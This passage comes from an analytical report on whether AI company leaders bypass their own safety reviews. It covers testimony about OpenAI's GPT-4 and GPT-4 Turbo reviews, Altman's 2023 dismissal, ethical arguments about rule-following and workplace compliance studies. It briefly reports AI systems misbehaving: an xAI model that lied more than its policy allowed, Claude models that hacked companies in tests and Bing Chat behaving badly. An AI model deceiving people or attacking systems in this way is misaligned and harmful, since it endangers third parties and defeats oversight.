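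How to classify this case depends on whether OpenAI released either of the other two additions before the safety board approved it. If it did, this was a completed bypass, concealed by the false information the directors had received. If both additions waited for approval, Altman gave the directors false information about a review that nobody skipped. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* does not report which happened, so "concealed bypass" is a provisional label. The false statement would have done some damage in either case, because directors who think the safety board has approved a feature have little reason to ask about it.

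### The test in India

Rosie Campbell testified in May 2026 that Microsoft gave people in India access to a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated the model. Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on a team that prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and left after the company disbanded the team. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony, which matches Hagey's account. Hagey adds that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test.

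Press reports from early 2023 provide some independent support. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had publicly tested Bing Chat in India in November 2022, about three months before announcing it. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not initially disclose the test. The product and country match those in Campbell's account, so this was probably the same test.

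Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the safety board does not contradict her claim that Microsoft deployed the model before the board reviewed it. A later review would not satisfy a rule that requires review before first release.

The case that this was a completed bypass is therefore quite strong. The rule covered deployment in Microsoft's products, and a test on ordinary members of the public counts as a "release" unless the word is read narrowly. The joint board had to approve, and both Campbell and Hagey's sources say the test came before its decision. Microsoft could still argue that the trial was too small to count, or that the version it used fell below the thresholds. The full text of the procedure would probably settle both points.

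It is less clear that any particular leader exempted himself. Microsoft ran the test, and neither Campbell's reported testimony nor the summary of Hagey's book identifies who approved it. The complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the directors, which is serious only if he knew. Neither account establishes when he found out. If he knew and stayed silent, he helped conceal that Microsoft had bypassed a rule the two companies shared. If he did not know, Microsoft was able to bypass the joint board without OpenAI's chief executive noticing, a different problem that arguably undermines the rule just as much.

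Campbell objected to the precedent, though she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk. She wanted the company to have safety processes that people reliably followed by the time the models became more powerful. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, likewise told the court that "what matters is the process issue".

Microsoft could have asked for permission, even if reviewing a low-risk model is mostly paperwork and a sensible board would have let the test go ahead. It is also easier to call a model low-risk after the fact. Windows Central reported documented complaints about the chatbot during the Indian test. After the public launch, the chatbot behaved badly enough in long conversations that Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns. If the Indian test used essentially the same system, a review could have found problems,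 even if none were catastrophic.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The best evidence concerns the review that Altman reportedly told Murati she could skip. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records the October 2025 sworn testimony of OpenAI's cofounder and former chief scientist, suggests that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's own deposition, shown in court on video on 6 May 2026, is stronger evidence than anything in the other two cases because she took part in both key conversations, one with Altman and one with Jason Kwon.

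She spoke more carefully than some of the headlines suggested. When a lawyer asked whether, "as you understand it", Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's decision, she answered "No". Peters reports that she described a "misalignment" between the two men and said she had confirmed that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". Her testimony is first-hand evidence of what each man told her, but only second-hand evidence of what the legal department had decided, because she relied on Kwon for that.

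The distinction matters because Kwon may not have been the only lawyer involved. He joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and later became its chief strategy officer. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he was sure Kwon was still general counsel at the time, and Sutskever did not remember. If Kwon had already changed jobs, another lawyer could in principle have told Altman that the model was exempt. That opinion would not have been absurd, since GPT-4 Turbo was a newer version of a model the safety board had already reviewed. But the lawyer's question is not evidence that Kwon had changed jobs, and Murati presumably went to him because she thought he would know.

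Sutskever's evidence adds very little independent confirmation. In 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, with a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). He testified that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He acknowledged that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, though he thought he did at the time. When asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, he called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

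So this incident has only one witness. The screenshots are still valuable because people wrote those messages before there was any lawsuit, and a reader who could see them would not have to rely on anyone's memory. Kwon's own account would be even more valuable.

Murati may benefit if Altman looks bad, because she has since founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But much of what she said would not have helped someone trying to get rid of him. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that when a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid and honest by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time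 and answered "not always". If she had been determined to damage him, she would probably have gone further.

She also told the court that her criticism was "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job in a complex organisation and wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her. This matters because it means she was not accusing him of trying to release a model he knew to be dangerous. But the incident still concerns safety, because a chief executive who wrongly tells his chief technology officer that a review is unnecessary has both managed her badly and nearly caused the company to skip a safety review.

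If Murati's account is right, this is the only one of the three cases in which a bypass was clearly attempted but not completed, since the model still went to the board. Altman may have attempted it deliberately, or he may have misunderstood the lawyers and made a careless error about whether the rule applied. Either way, the safeguard worked only because a senior executive doubted what her boss had told her and knew whom to ask. A junior engineer who heard the same thing from the chief executive would probably have believed it.

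### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May, six days after the court saw Murati's deposition. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified under oath that Altman lied, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I think so." He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

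Such a broad denial is hard to check because it doesn't identify which statement is wrong. Altman could have said that he never mentioned the lawyers to Murati, or that he did and they had cleared the model, and someone could then have checked either claim. Miscommunication could explain the GPT-4 Turbo incident, in which legal advice passed through several people. It is a less plausible explanation for the three additions, because a chief executive who was unsure whether the safety board had approved them could have looked it up before telling his directors.

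Musk's side relied heavily on the argument that any single incident might be an honest mistake, but several in the same direction are unlikely to be. This argument is sound when the incidents come from separate sources, but here the sources overlap. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, which went to Toner, McCauley and the third independent director, Adam D'Angelo. Treating them all as separate witnesses to Altman's dishonesty would count some of the evidence several times.

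There is nevertheless more than one source. Toner was on the board that heard Altman's statement about the GPT-4 approvals, so she knew what he had said without the memo, and Murati separately checked the claim about GPT-4 Turbo with Kwon. There are only two separate reports that Altman wrongly told a colleague or director that a safety review was complete or unnecessary, but both errors made OpenAI's products look closer to release than they were. It seems more likely than not that Altman was at least careless about whether such statements were true, though the public evidence does not establish that he knew they were false.

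### The dismissal and return of November 2023

OpenAI's directors had more power than any court to act on these complaints, and for a few days they did. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns to her. The independent directors then asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, and testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

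On 16 November the board voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The directors were reluctant to explain further. At one meeting, Murati and other executives threatened that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the decision or resigned within thirty minutes. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Within days the directors agreed to his return. Altman testified that he had agreed to come back only if the old board left, and of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed.

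Several of the board's grievances against Altman had nothing to do with safety reviews, so his dismissal should not be read as a verdict on the three safety cases. Toner said there was "no one single cause". The directors were surprised to learn, for example, that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner also believed that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever, who voted with her to dismiss Altman, had at one point supported her removal.

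The directors' complaint about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is harder to classify. Toner says they learned about the launch on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but those ties matter less here because she agrees with Toner and McCauley.

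The launch still doesn't count as an exemption under the test's first question, because none of these witnesses is reported to have identified a rule that required Altman to tell the directors beforehand. OpenAI's current leaders have also stressed that the company released ChatGPT as a research project and did not expect it to become so popular. Directors may reasonably fire a chief executive who makes their job harder by surprising them with a new product, but he has exempted himself from a safety commitment only if one required him to tell them first.

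Altman's return did not show that the complaints were false. The employees who demanded it had heard very little about why he was dismissed. They also had money at stake. McCauley testified that the crisis coincided with a tender offer, which lets employees sell shares. Sutskever said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati feared it was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both wanted Altman back, or at least preferred him to the alternative, but both later testified that he had been dishonest.

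The directors could have investigated more before they acted. Sutskever later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not checked Murati's information with Kwon, and he had repeated a third-hand claim about Altman's earlier career without checking it. If the directors had obtained Kwon's account and the safety board's approval records before the vote, they would have had something specific to show the executives who gave them thirty minutes.

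### Evidence from other developers

xAI's release of a model that lied more often than its own policy allowed is in one respect better documented than anything at OpenAI. It does not depend on anyone's memory, because an outsider can compare the limit with the score. If the limit applied, xAI completed an open bypass. The company's answer, that a model designed for coding fell outside the rule, at least tells critics exactly what they would have to refute. But a score cannot show who made the decision, so the case is strong evidence about the company and weak evidence about any individual executive.

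xAI's safety record also came up in Musk's lawsuit. Musk lost a fight to keep it out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), and OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. TechCrunch reports that she gave this as her "speculative opinion". It was a useful point for the defence, since it made Musk look like an unlikely champion of safety. It is not evidence that a leader at either company did or did not skip a review.

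Anthropic itself disclosed most of its documented lapses, such as the late round of evaluations. Companies seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves, so these admissions are reliable for what they cover, but Anthropic chose what to include. They show the company falling short of its policy, not an executive claiming to be exempt from it. The tests in which Claude models hacked three companies could be more serious if someone senior agreed to run them without monitoring that the policy required.

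Even with good documents, it would be harder to prove that leaders at Google DeepMind and Meta had exempted themselves from their safety commitments, because the companies' 2025 frameworks did not clearly name the person with the final say. If a leaked email showed a Meta executive approving a launch over the objections of safety staff, the company could reply that the executive belonged to the leadership team that had the final say. At OpenAI, by contrast, a particular board had to review particular models before release, so a witness could say whether it had done so.

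The longer list of cases at OpenAI doesn't show that its leaders exempt themselves more often than others do, because events there were unusually well documented. Musk's lawsuit forced former executives to answer questions under oath, and the failed dismissal of Altman gave directors and journalists a reason to reconstruct what had happened. A company whose founders never fell out could have done the same things and left almost no public record. The OpenAI evidence is also selective, since a competitor's lawyers chose many of the questions and had little reason to ask about reviews that went smoothly. To compare developers fairly, an outsider would need the same records from each, starting with the date every model went to review and the date anyone first used it.

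## Deciding whether the rule still binds staff and whether leaders may still enforce it

Suppose an AI developer requires its engineers to keep model weights, the files of numbers that training produces, on secured machines. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An engineer finds out that an executive has been copying the weights to his laptop without a waiver so that he can work on flights. The rule slows her own work, and she wonders whether she still has to follow it.

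A sympathetic colleague tells the engineer that the rule has lost its legitimacy. He could mean that staff no longer have a reason to follow it, that the company's leaders no longer have the authority to issue it, or that those leaders no longer have the standing (roughly, the right to criticise) to blame people who break it. The executive's laptop barely changes the engineer's reason to secure the weights. It may weaken the company's authority, depending on what the company does next, and the executive has probably lost his standing to blame her. All three are questions of normative legitimacy, which surveys can't settle.

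### The people the rule protects

The best reason to secure the weights is that a thief might use the model to hurt people, for instance through cyberattacks. The potential victims haven't broken any rule, so the executive's conduct doesn't excuse the engineer for exposing them to more risk. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, the philosopher N. P. Adams imagines a government that takes no responsibility for what its commands do to its citizens, and argues that it has no genuine authority over them. The citizens may still have to store industrial chemicals as its laws require, because those laws are a good guide to storing chemicals safely.

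After an executive has made an unprotected copy of the weights, an engineer still reduces the risk of theft by not making her own, unless thieves are almost certain to get his. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each laptop copy has an independent one in ten chance of theft in a given year. If only the executive has one, the chance that someone steals the weights is 10%. If the engineer makes one too, the chance rises to 19%, because a thief needs only one copy. Her copy adds nine percentage points, compared with ten if he had followed the rule. In general, if his copy has a chance *p* of theft and hers a chance *q*, hers adds *q*(1 − *p*), so his breach removes nearly all the risk she would add only if *p* is close to one. Even then, her copy may let a second, more dangerous thief get the weights.

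A leader's breach matters more when a rule works only because everybody follows it. Suppose staff must log every access to the weights so that the security team can treat any unlogged access as an intrusion. If executives routinely skip the log, an unlogged access is no longer a sign of an intruder, and an engineer's entries lose much of their value. She then has less reason to log, though she should probably tell the security team that its check no longer works before she stops.

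The appeal to potential victims is also weaker when a breach puts them in little danger, which was roughly Rosie Campbell's view of the GPT-4 test in India. A duty to comply then has to rest more on what staff owe one another or on the company's authority.

### What staff owe one another

Many philosophers explain duties to follow shared rules by the principle of fair play, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955. On this principle, when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who have accepted the restrictions have a right to expect others who have benefited to accept them too. The American political philosopher John Rawls refined the idea in 1964. He considered schemes that are just and mutually beneficial, work only if "everyone, or nearly everyone" cooperates, require some sacrifice from each person, and can benefit people who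 don't contribute. Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme, he argued, has a duty to do their part.

Hart held that people owe the duty to the other cooperating members, even where officials have the job of enforcing the rules. The engineer therefore still owes it to the colleagues who put up with the same slow connection, even though the executive isn't doing his part. Those colleagues could complain of unfairness if she copied the weights, though the executive hardly could. They also have a complaint against him, because he enjoys the security that their restraint provides without putting up with the inconvenience himself.

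A scheme that needs only nearly everyone to comply doesn't end when one person defects. The American philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, thinks the duty to comply can survive many more defections. He imagines a community that bans evening lawn watering to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered. A member who waters anyway still takes advantage of neighbours who don't. By the same reasoning, the engineer can't excuse her copy by pointing out that the company's security would survive it.

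The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes Robert Nozick's objection to the principle. He imagined neighbours setting up a public entertainment system and assigning each resident a day to run it, and argued that a resident who has enjoyed some of the programmes doesn't owe them a day's work. Simmons objects that citizens mostly receive benefits such as national defence without accepting them in any meaningful sense. Both objections have less force inside a company. The engineer applied for her job knowing that it came with rules, and she accepts a salary and perhaps shares whose value depends on nobody stealing the weights.

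The duty of fair play would no longer bind junior staff if most senior staff kept copies of the weights on their laptops, because nearly everyone would no longer be cooperating and the rule would only burden junior staff. Simmons also considers it fair for people to carry burdens in proportion to the benefits a scheme allows them, so a junior engineer who gains little would owe less than an executive whose fortune depends on the company. She might then owe her colleagues very little. She still shouldn't copy the weights, because a thief could use them to cause harm.

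### Whether the company can still give orders

Authority matters most when staff can't see the reason for a rule. The engineer understands why model weights belong on secured machines, so she would have reason to keep them there even without a rule. But suppose the security team tells her to stop using a software tool immediately and won't explain why, because an explanation could tip off attackers. She then has to decide whether to stop simply because they told her to.

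The argument most damaging to the company comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. His book *The Morality of Law* (1964) described eight ways to fail to make law. As *Declaring Law* (2025) summarises his requirements, rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, fairly stable and possible to follow, and officials must administer them consistently with their purpose. Fuller called this last requirement congruence between official action and declared rule. He thought a total failure to meet any of the eight would leave a society with no legal system at all, rather than a bad one. In his view, a government in effect assures citizens that it will judge them by the rules it has published, and if it breaks that assurance completely, they have no duty to obey.

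One executive copying files to a laptop falls far short of total failure. Fuller's argument fits better if the company punishes engineers for laptop copies but never executives, because it is then applying a different rule from the one it announced. But Fuller did not extend congruence to managers. In a reply to critics added to the 1969 edition, he contrasted law with managerial direction, in which a superior gives orders to achieve his own purposes and may depart from his general instructions when they don't serve those purposes. An internal storage rule looks a lot like managerial direction, while a published safety framework looks more like law, since the company invites outsiders to rely on it. Fuller's argument therefore has more force against a chief executive who releases a model without a review that the framework requires than against one who breaks a storage rule.

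Fuller also wrote that a government must respect the "justified expectations" it creates by how it treats situations its announced rules don't cover (quoted in DBx 2021, on the blog Cafe Hayek). Suppose the storage rule doesn't mention encrypted backup drives, and staff of every rank have openly used them for a year. If the company wants to forbid the drives, it should say so, and it can't fairly punish the first engineer it catches using one.

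In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have. Placani (2021) sets out Raz's conditions in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. An authority is legitimate only if people act on their reasons better by following its directives than by judging for themselves, and only on matters where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself. Its directives should also rest mainly on reasons that already apply to those people. When these conditions hold, a directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh.

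The engineer has strong reasons not to let anyone steal the weights, and the security team knows far more about theft than she does. The executive's laptop doesn't make the team less expert, so on Raz's account she should still follow its unexplained order. The laptop matters only as evidence of whether the team bases its decisions on risk. If the team knew about it and ignored it because of the executive's rank, some of its other decisions may also depend on rank, and she has less reason to defer. If the team didn't know, she has learned little about its rules, since people often break rules they think are sound.

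Raz also thought that a state's authority varies with the person and the law, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "piecemeal" authority. A company's authority could vary in the same way. Its leaders might lose authority over launches after misleading colleagues about safety reviews, while its security team kept its authority over storage.

It is harder to say how the engineer could know any of this. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby asks whether Raz implicitly requires people to believe reliably that the authority meets his conditions. If Raz does, concealing a breach may do more damage than the breach itself, because an engineer who learns that executives hid their copies can no longer easily tell which rules the company takes seriously, even if all of them are sound. Placani doubts that people can often know that an authority is legitimate, and thinks that Raz's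 main condition at most justifies them in acting as if it were. That may be enough for the engineer, who has to decide what to do about the software tool either way.

Adams asks more of authorities than Raz does. For Adams, people who give orders must also accept responsibility for them and be trustworthy enough, given how much others stand to lose by obeying. Adams imagines you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor when you find badly injured strangers, far from help. You should do what she tells you. But if she mainly wants to study hiking injuries, you should treat her instructions as information and check them against your own judgement. An executive who thinks of security as something for other people is a bit like a doctor who mainly wants to study the injuries.

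In an organisation, however, Adams looks for trustworthiness in the whole system, because officials get their authority from it and not from their personal virtues. A company with one untrustworthy executive therefore keeps its authority if it can catch and stop him. Its response after someone reports the laptop is more informative than his conduct. If the security team wipes the copy and the executive faces the same consequences as anyone else, the system has worked. If the company does nothing, the engineer has good reason to doubt its commitment to security, and to think harder about the next order she doesn't understand.

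The executive might also ask her to copy the weights for him. She has no duty to do so under any of these accounts. If his position doesn't include the power to waive the storage rule, his instruction to break it has no more authority than a colleague's, and she should refuse for the same reason she shouldn't make a copy for herself.

### Who may blame the engineer

Suppose the engineer gives in and makes her own copy, and the executive reproaches her when he finds out. She will probably answer that he does the same. She is still at fault, because she has put the same people at risk. Others may rightly blame her for that, but it is less clear that the executive may.

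Many philosophers think that a leader who breaks a rule may not blame others for breaking it, but they disagree about why. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that a hypocrite treats other people's interest in being protected from moral criticism as less important than his own, because he shields himself from criticism while exposing them to it. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, object that this doesn't explain what is wrong with hypocritical blame that a person keeps to himself. They argue instead that the hypocrite is disposed, without justification, to blame others but not himself for breaking a rule that he is also at fault for breaking.

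Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that people have a right to blame one another because they are moral equals. In their view, the hypocrite implicitly rejects that equality with respect to this rule, and someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right. They compare the hypocrite to a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance.

On this account, the executive lacks the standing to reproach the engineer for copying weights. He could still reproach her for faking a test result, provided he would blame himself for doing the same. He regains his standing on copying weights if he comes to blame himself for the laptop as he would blame anyone else. An apology is evidence that he blames himself, but doesn't restore his standing on its own.

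Favouritism has the same effect. Fritz and Miller give the example of a mother who scolds only one of her two sons when both are equally at fault. A security chief who reprimands engineers but excuses executives is in much the same position, even if the chief has never copied anything. This matters because the security chief is more likely than the executive to deal with the engineer's breach.

Macalester Bell rejects the idea that hypocrites lose the right to blame. People can be mean, petty or arrogant when they blame someone, but nobody concludes that these faults take away their right to do it. Bell sees no reason to treat hypocrisy differently, especially as people can learn from the morally corrupt as well as from the pure. Fritz and Miller answer that an arrogant person, unlike a hypocrite, need not exempt himself from the standard he applies to others, and that whether blame does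 any good is a separate question from whether someone has the right to express it.

Fritz and Miller are right that usefulness doesn't create a right, but one step in their argument is weak. An executive who thinks he is unusually careful with his laptop may be wrong and unfair, but he isn't obviously denying that engineers are his moral equals. Fritz and Miller would reply that an unjustified difference is itself an implicit denial. The dispute is still open. Shea's *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* reports serious objections to all the usual explanations of what is wrong with hypocrisy, while *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the appeal to equality against three recent challenges. Isserow and Klein propose instead that hypocrites undermine their own claim to moral authority in a community. That may describe the executive best, since he would now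 be unlikely to persuade anyone with a security lecture.

Whatever the right explanation, Bell's point about usefulness matters when other people's safety is at stake. If the executive tells the engineer that her copy is dangerous, he is correct, and she should delete it even if he had no right to be indignant. Likewise, an engineer who once made a copy herself may lack standing to condemn the executive, but she can still report him, because the security team needs the information, not her moral judgement.

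Leaders who lose the standing to blame don't necessarily lose the right to enforce. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being justified in enforcing directives from having the power to impose duties, and both from having a right to rule. The company should delete the engineer's copy, and may well be right to suspend her access, no matter who else has broken the rule, because those steps protect people. Dismissing her is harder to defend if the executive keeps his job, because although she may deserve it, the company would be treating like cases differently. It could remove the unfairness by punishing him too or by reducing her penalty, but punishing both would probably do more for the people the rule protects.

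Star and Delmas's *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* contrasts Raz's view with Stephen Darwall's, which treats authority as the standing to make demands on people and hold them to account. If Darwall is right, an executive who lacks the standing to hold the engineer to account for the storage rule may also lack the standing to demand that she follow it. Colleagues who have kept the rule could still demand that she do so.

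### Whether an executive's job justifies a different rule

The executive may reply that his job is different and needs different rules. If so, he isn't a hypocrite, because Fritz and Miller condemn only unjustified differences. An ambulance driver on an emergency call can go through a red light and still blame other motorists who do. Scott Hershovitz, in *The Role of Authority*, argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to authority's role and should look at the roles that people play. Companies give people different roles, and few people object when a chief executive sees budgets that an engineer can't.

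But the difference has to be relevant to the rule. The executive's responsibility for strategy doesn't explain why he needs the weights on a laptop. He could use the model over a secure connection, or do something else on the flight. The storage rule inconveniences the engineer too. If anything, his job is a reason for stricter rules, because he travels more than she does and spies are more likely to target him. He probably also gains more from the company's success, so on Simmons's view of fair shares he should carry more of the burden. Anthropic seems to have reasoned similarly when it recommended industry-wide controls on internal use that would bind even chief executives.

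The reply works better for the head of incident response, who may need to copy the weights to an isolated machine to check whether an intruder has tampered with them. This copy serves the purpose of the storage rule, and most engineers never need to make one. A well-written rule would allow the copy in advance and require extra protection for it. The rule would also describe the task rather than the person, so that a junior analyst who took over the investigation would have the same permission. If the executive would not let an engineer with the same flights and deadline take the weights home, he is relying on his rank to justify doing it himself.

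A company shouldn't hide an exception to its rule, even a justified one. If it told engineers that the storage rule applied to everyone, they accepted the slower connection on the understanding that their leaders had too. Most of them would probably have agreed to an exception for investigating intrusions, but they should have had the chance to object to one for working during flights.

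## Whether staff follow rules because they find them legitimate

To predict whether an engineer will keep model weights on secured machines or copy them to her laptop after an executive breaks a safety rule, one first needs to know why staff follow rules at companies where no such breach has come to light. Employees who find their company's rules legitimate report following them more, even when nobody is watching, but it is much less clear that legitimacy is the reason. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the best-known answer in workplace research, Tom Tyler and Steven Blader's argument that employees follow rules mainly because they find them legitimate, and less because they fear punishment.

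### Command-and-control and self-regulation

Tyler and Blader compare two models. Under command-and-control, employees weigh what they gain by breaking a rule against the penalty they might face. The engineer copies the weights if the convenience is worth more to her than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Under self-regulation, employees follow rules because they think they should. They feel this obligation if they believe that the people in charge are entitled to make the rules (perceived legitimacy) or that the company's values match their own.

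The models' predictions differ most when nobody is watching. If the engineer has no chance of getting caught, the size of the penalty no longer matters. The command-and-control model then predicts that she will do whatever is convenient, while the self-regulation model predicts that she will behave much as before.

Tyler also sees drawbacks in relying on punishment to run a company. Monitoring staff costs money, signals distrust and gives them a reason to hide what they do. The expense matters less at an AI developer, where most work happens on the company's own computers and is fairly cheap to log. But the incentive to hide things probably matters more there, because a safety team needs engineers to volunteer bad news.

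### The bankers and the national sample

The first of two studies that Tyler and Blader published in 2005 used confidential questionnaires from 540 employees, from clerks to managers, at one division of a multinational bank. In their article for NYU Stern, Blader and Tyler report that the average respondent was 42, had been with the bank for 13 years and earned $84,000. As well-paid, settled professionals, they resemble AI researchers a bit more than most survey respondents do.

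The questionnaire asked people to rate, from 1 (never) to 6 (very often), how often they followed their supervisor's policies (compliance), followed company policies when "no one will know whether you did or not" (deference), and neglected work rules or instructions (rule-breaking). Other questions covered legitimacy, shared values, how closely supervisors watched for breaches, and how much getting caught would hurt. Among the bankers, legitimacy and shared values predicted behaviour better than monitoring and punishment did.

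People may not describe their own rule-following honestly, so the second study surveyed 4,430 US employees and also asked 831 supervisors to rate their staff, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. In the employees' own answers, legitimacy was again associated with all three kinds of behaviour and had a somewhat stronger effect than shared values. But the belief that supervisors would notice a breach now also predicted all three. When Blader and Tyler compared the two models as wholes, self-regulation better predicted deference and rule-breaking, while command-and-control better predicted ordinary compliance, contrary to their expectations. They repeated the analysis with the supervisors' ratings, and conclude from the two studies together that monitoring and punishment generally have the weaker influence.

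Tyler also cites an estimate that incentives at work explain around ten percent of the variance in employees' behaviour. The estimate comes from a 2000 book by Tyler and Blader, not from the 2005 studies. Variance measures how much employees differ from one another, and ten percent of it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The figure does not mean that incentives produce only a tenth of all compliance. If everyone at a bank faces the same auditors, monitoring can't explain much of the difference between one banker and another, even if all of them would steal without it. Tyler (2014) similarly concedes in *Reducing corporate criminality* that we do not know how much companies would break the law if they ran no risk of getting caught.

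### Written rules that apply to everyone

According to Tyler, employees see rules as legitimate mainly when managers make and apply them fairly, which includes being consistent. Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues (2018) tested consistency directly in *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following*. They describe it as not systematically exempting particular people or groups from rules meant to cover them, so their study is more relevant to leadership exemptions than Tyler and Blader's work.

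They began with an experiment on whether people are more likely to follow a rule when it is in writing. They asked 74 graduate students in public administration to imagine supervising an employee with too many unexcused absences. A rule required them to suspend the employee for a week. When the rule was written, 68% said they would follow it, compared with 36% when it was unwritten.

In a second experiment, Borry and colleagues gave 150 public works managers a rule requiring them to suspend without pay anyone who arrived late without an excuse four times in a pay period. This time they varied both whether the rule was written and whether the organisation applied it consistently. The table shows how many managers said they would follow it.

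| | Inconsistently applied | Consistently applied |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rule | 34% | 66% |
| Written rule | 81% | 97% |

A frontier safety framework is a written rule, so the bottom row is the relevant one. Inconsistency reduced the share of managers who would follow the rule from 97% to 81%, so the share who would break it rose more than sixfold, from 3% to 19%. An organisation can tolerate that increase when the rule concerns lateness, but it would be alarming for a rule about model weights, because a thief needs only one copy.

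However, the managers were deciding whether to punish a subordinate, not whether to obey a rule that inconvenienced them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether middle managers will enforce a rule than of whether engineers will keep it. Borry and colleagues also explain the effect of consistency without relying on legitimacy. They suggest that people look to their coworkers to learn what is acceptable. An engineer could follow coworkers' example and still think the company has every right to make the rule.

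They also surveyed staff at two local government organisations and received 713 usable replies. Employees who thought their workplace applied rules more consistently had more favourable attitudes to following them, but the effect was small. Each step up in consistency, such as from "some" rules applied consistently to "many or all", went with an increase of 0.36 points on a 12-point scale. Consistency, the use of written rules and a few background characteristics together explained about 7% of the variance, so Tyler's ten percent for incentives looks less small by comparison. Consistency helped only where many or all of the rules were in writing, perhaps because staff can't easily tell whether managers are applying an unwritten rule evenly.

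### A mostly null result

The theory did much worse in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, a 2018 study of corporate compliance with environmental law by Rorie, Simpson and colleagues. They sent a web survey to people with environmental responsibilities at American organisations, and about 12% of those they could reach responded. Each respondent read up to three invented scenarios and estimated how likely they would be to act as the manager did. In three of the five scenarios, the manager broke the law by ignoring a regulator's order, mislabelling hazardous waste or releasing a toxic substance into a waterway. In the other two, the company did more than the law required.

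Beliefs about legitimacy and fair procedure predicted very little. When each of the five scenarios is counted separately, only four of 38 tests of these beliefs were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. Three of the four concerned the regulator's order. Those who thought people should obey the law even when it conflicts with their own sense of right were less willing to ignore the order, but no less willing to mislabel waste or release toxins.

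Rorie and colleagues suggest that legitimacy matters when managers deal with a regulator directly, as they do when they receive an order. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the pattern in their data. The study also wasn't an ideal test, because they asked respondents how regulators ought to behave, not how regulators had treated them. It also concerned the legitimacy of the law, whereas developers write most of their safety rules themselves. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that Tyler and Blader's findings among bankers hold for every kind of corporate rule.

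### Respect for the rule and respect for the boss

A supervisor's request predicted behaviour in four of Rorie and colleagues' five scenarios. It made people more willing to ignore the order and mislabel waste, but also to cut pollution below the legal limit and tighten security at chemical stores. It had no clear effect on the release of toxins.

This exposes a problem with how Tyler and Blader measured legitimacy. Employees scored higher if they agreed that "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". This does no harm in most workplaces, because supervisors generally want staff to follow the rules. But if a chief executive tells an employee that a model doesn't need its safety review, an employee who thinks disobedience is seldom justified may be the most likely to skip the review. Mira Murati's decision to check with Jason Kwon would not have raised her score on that item.

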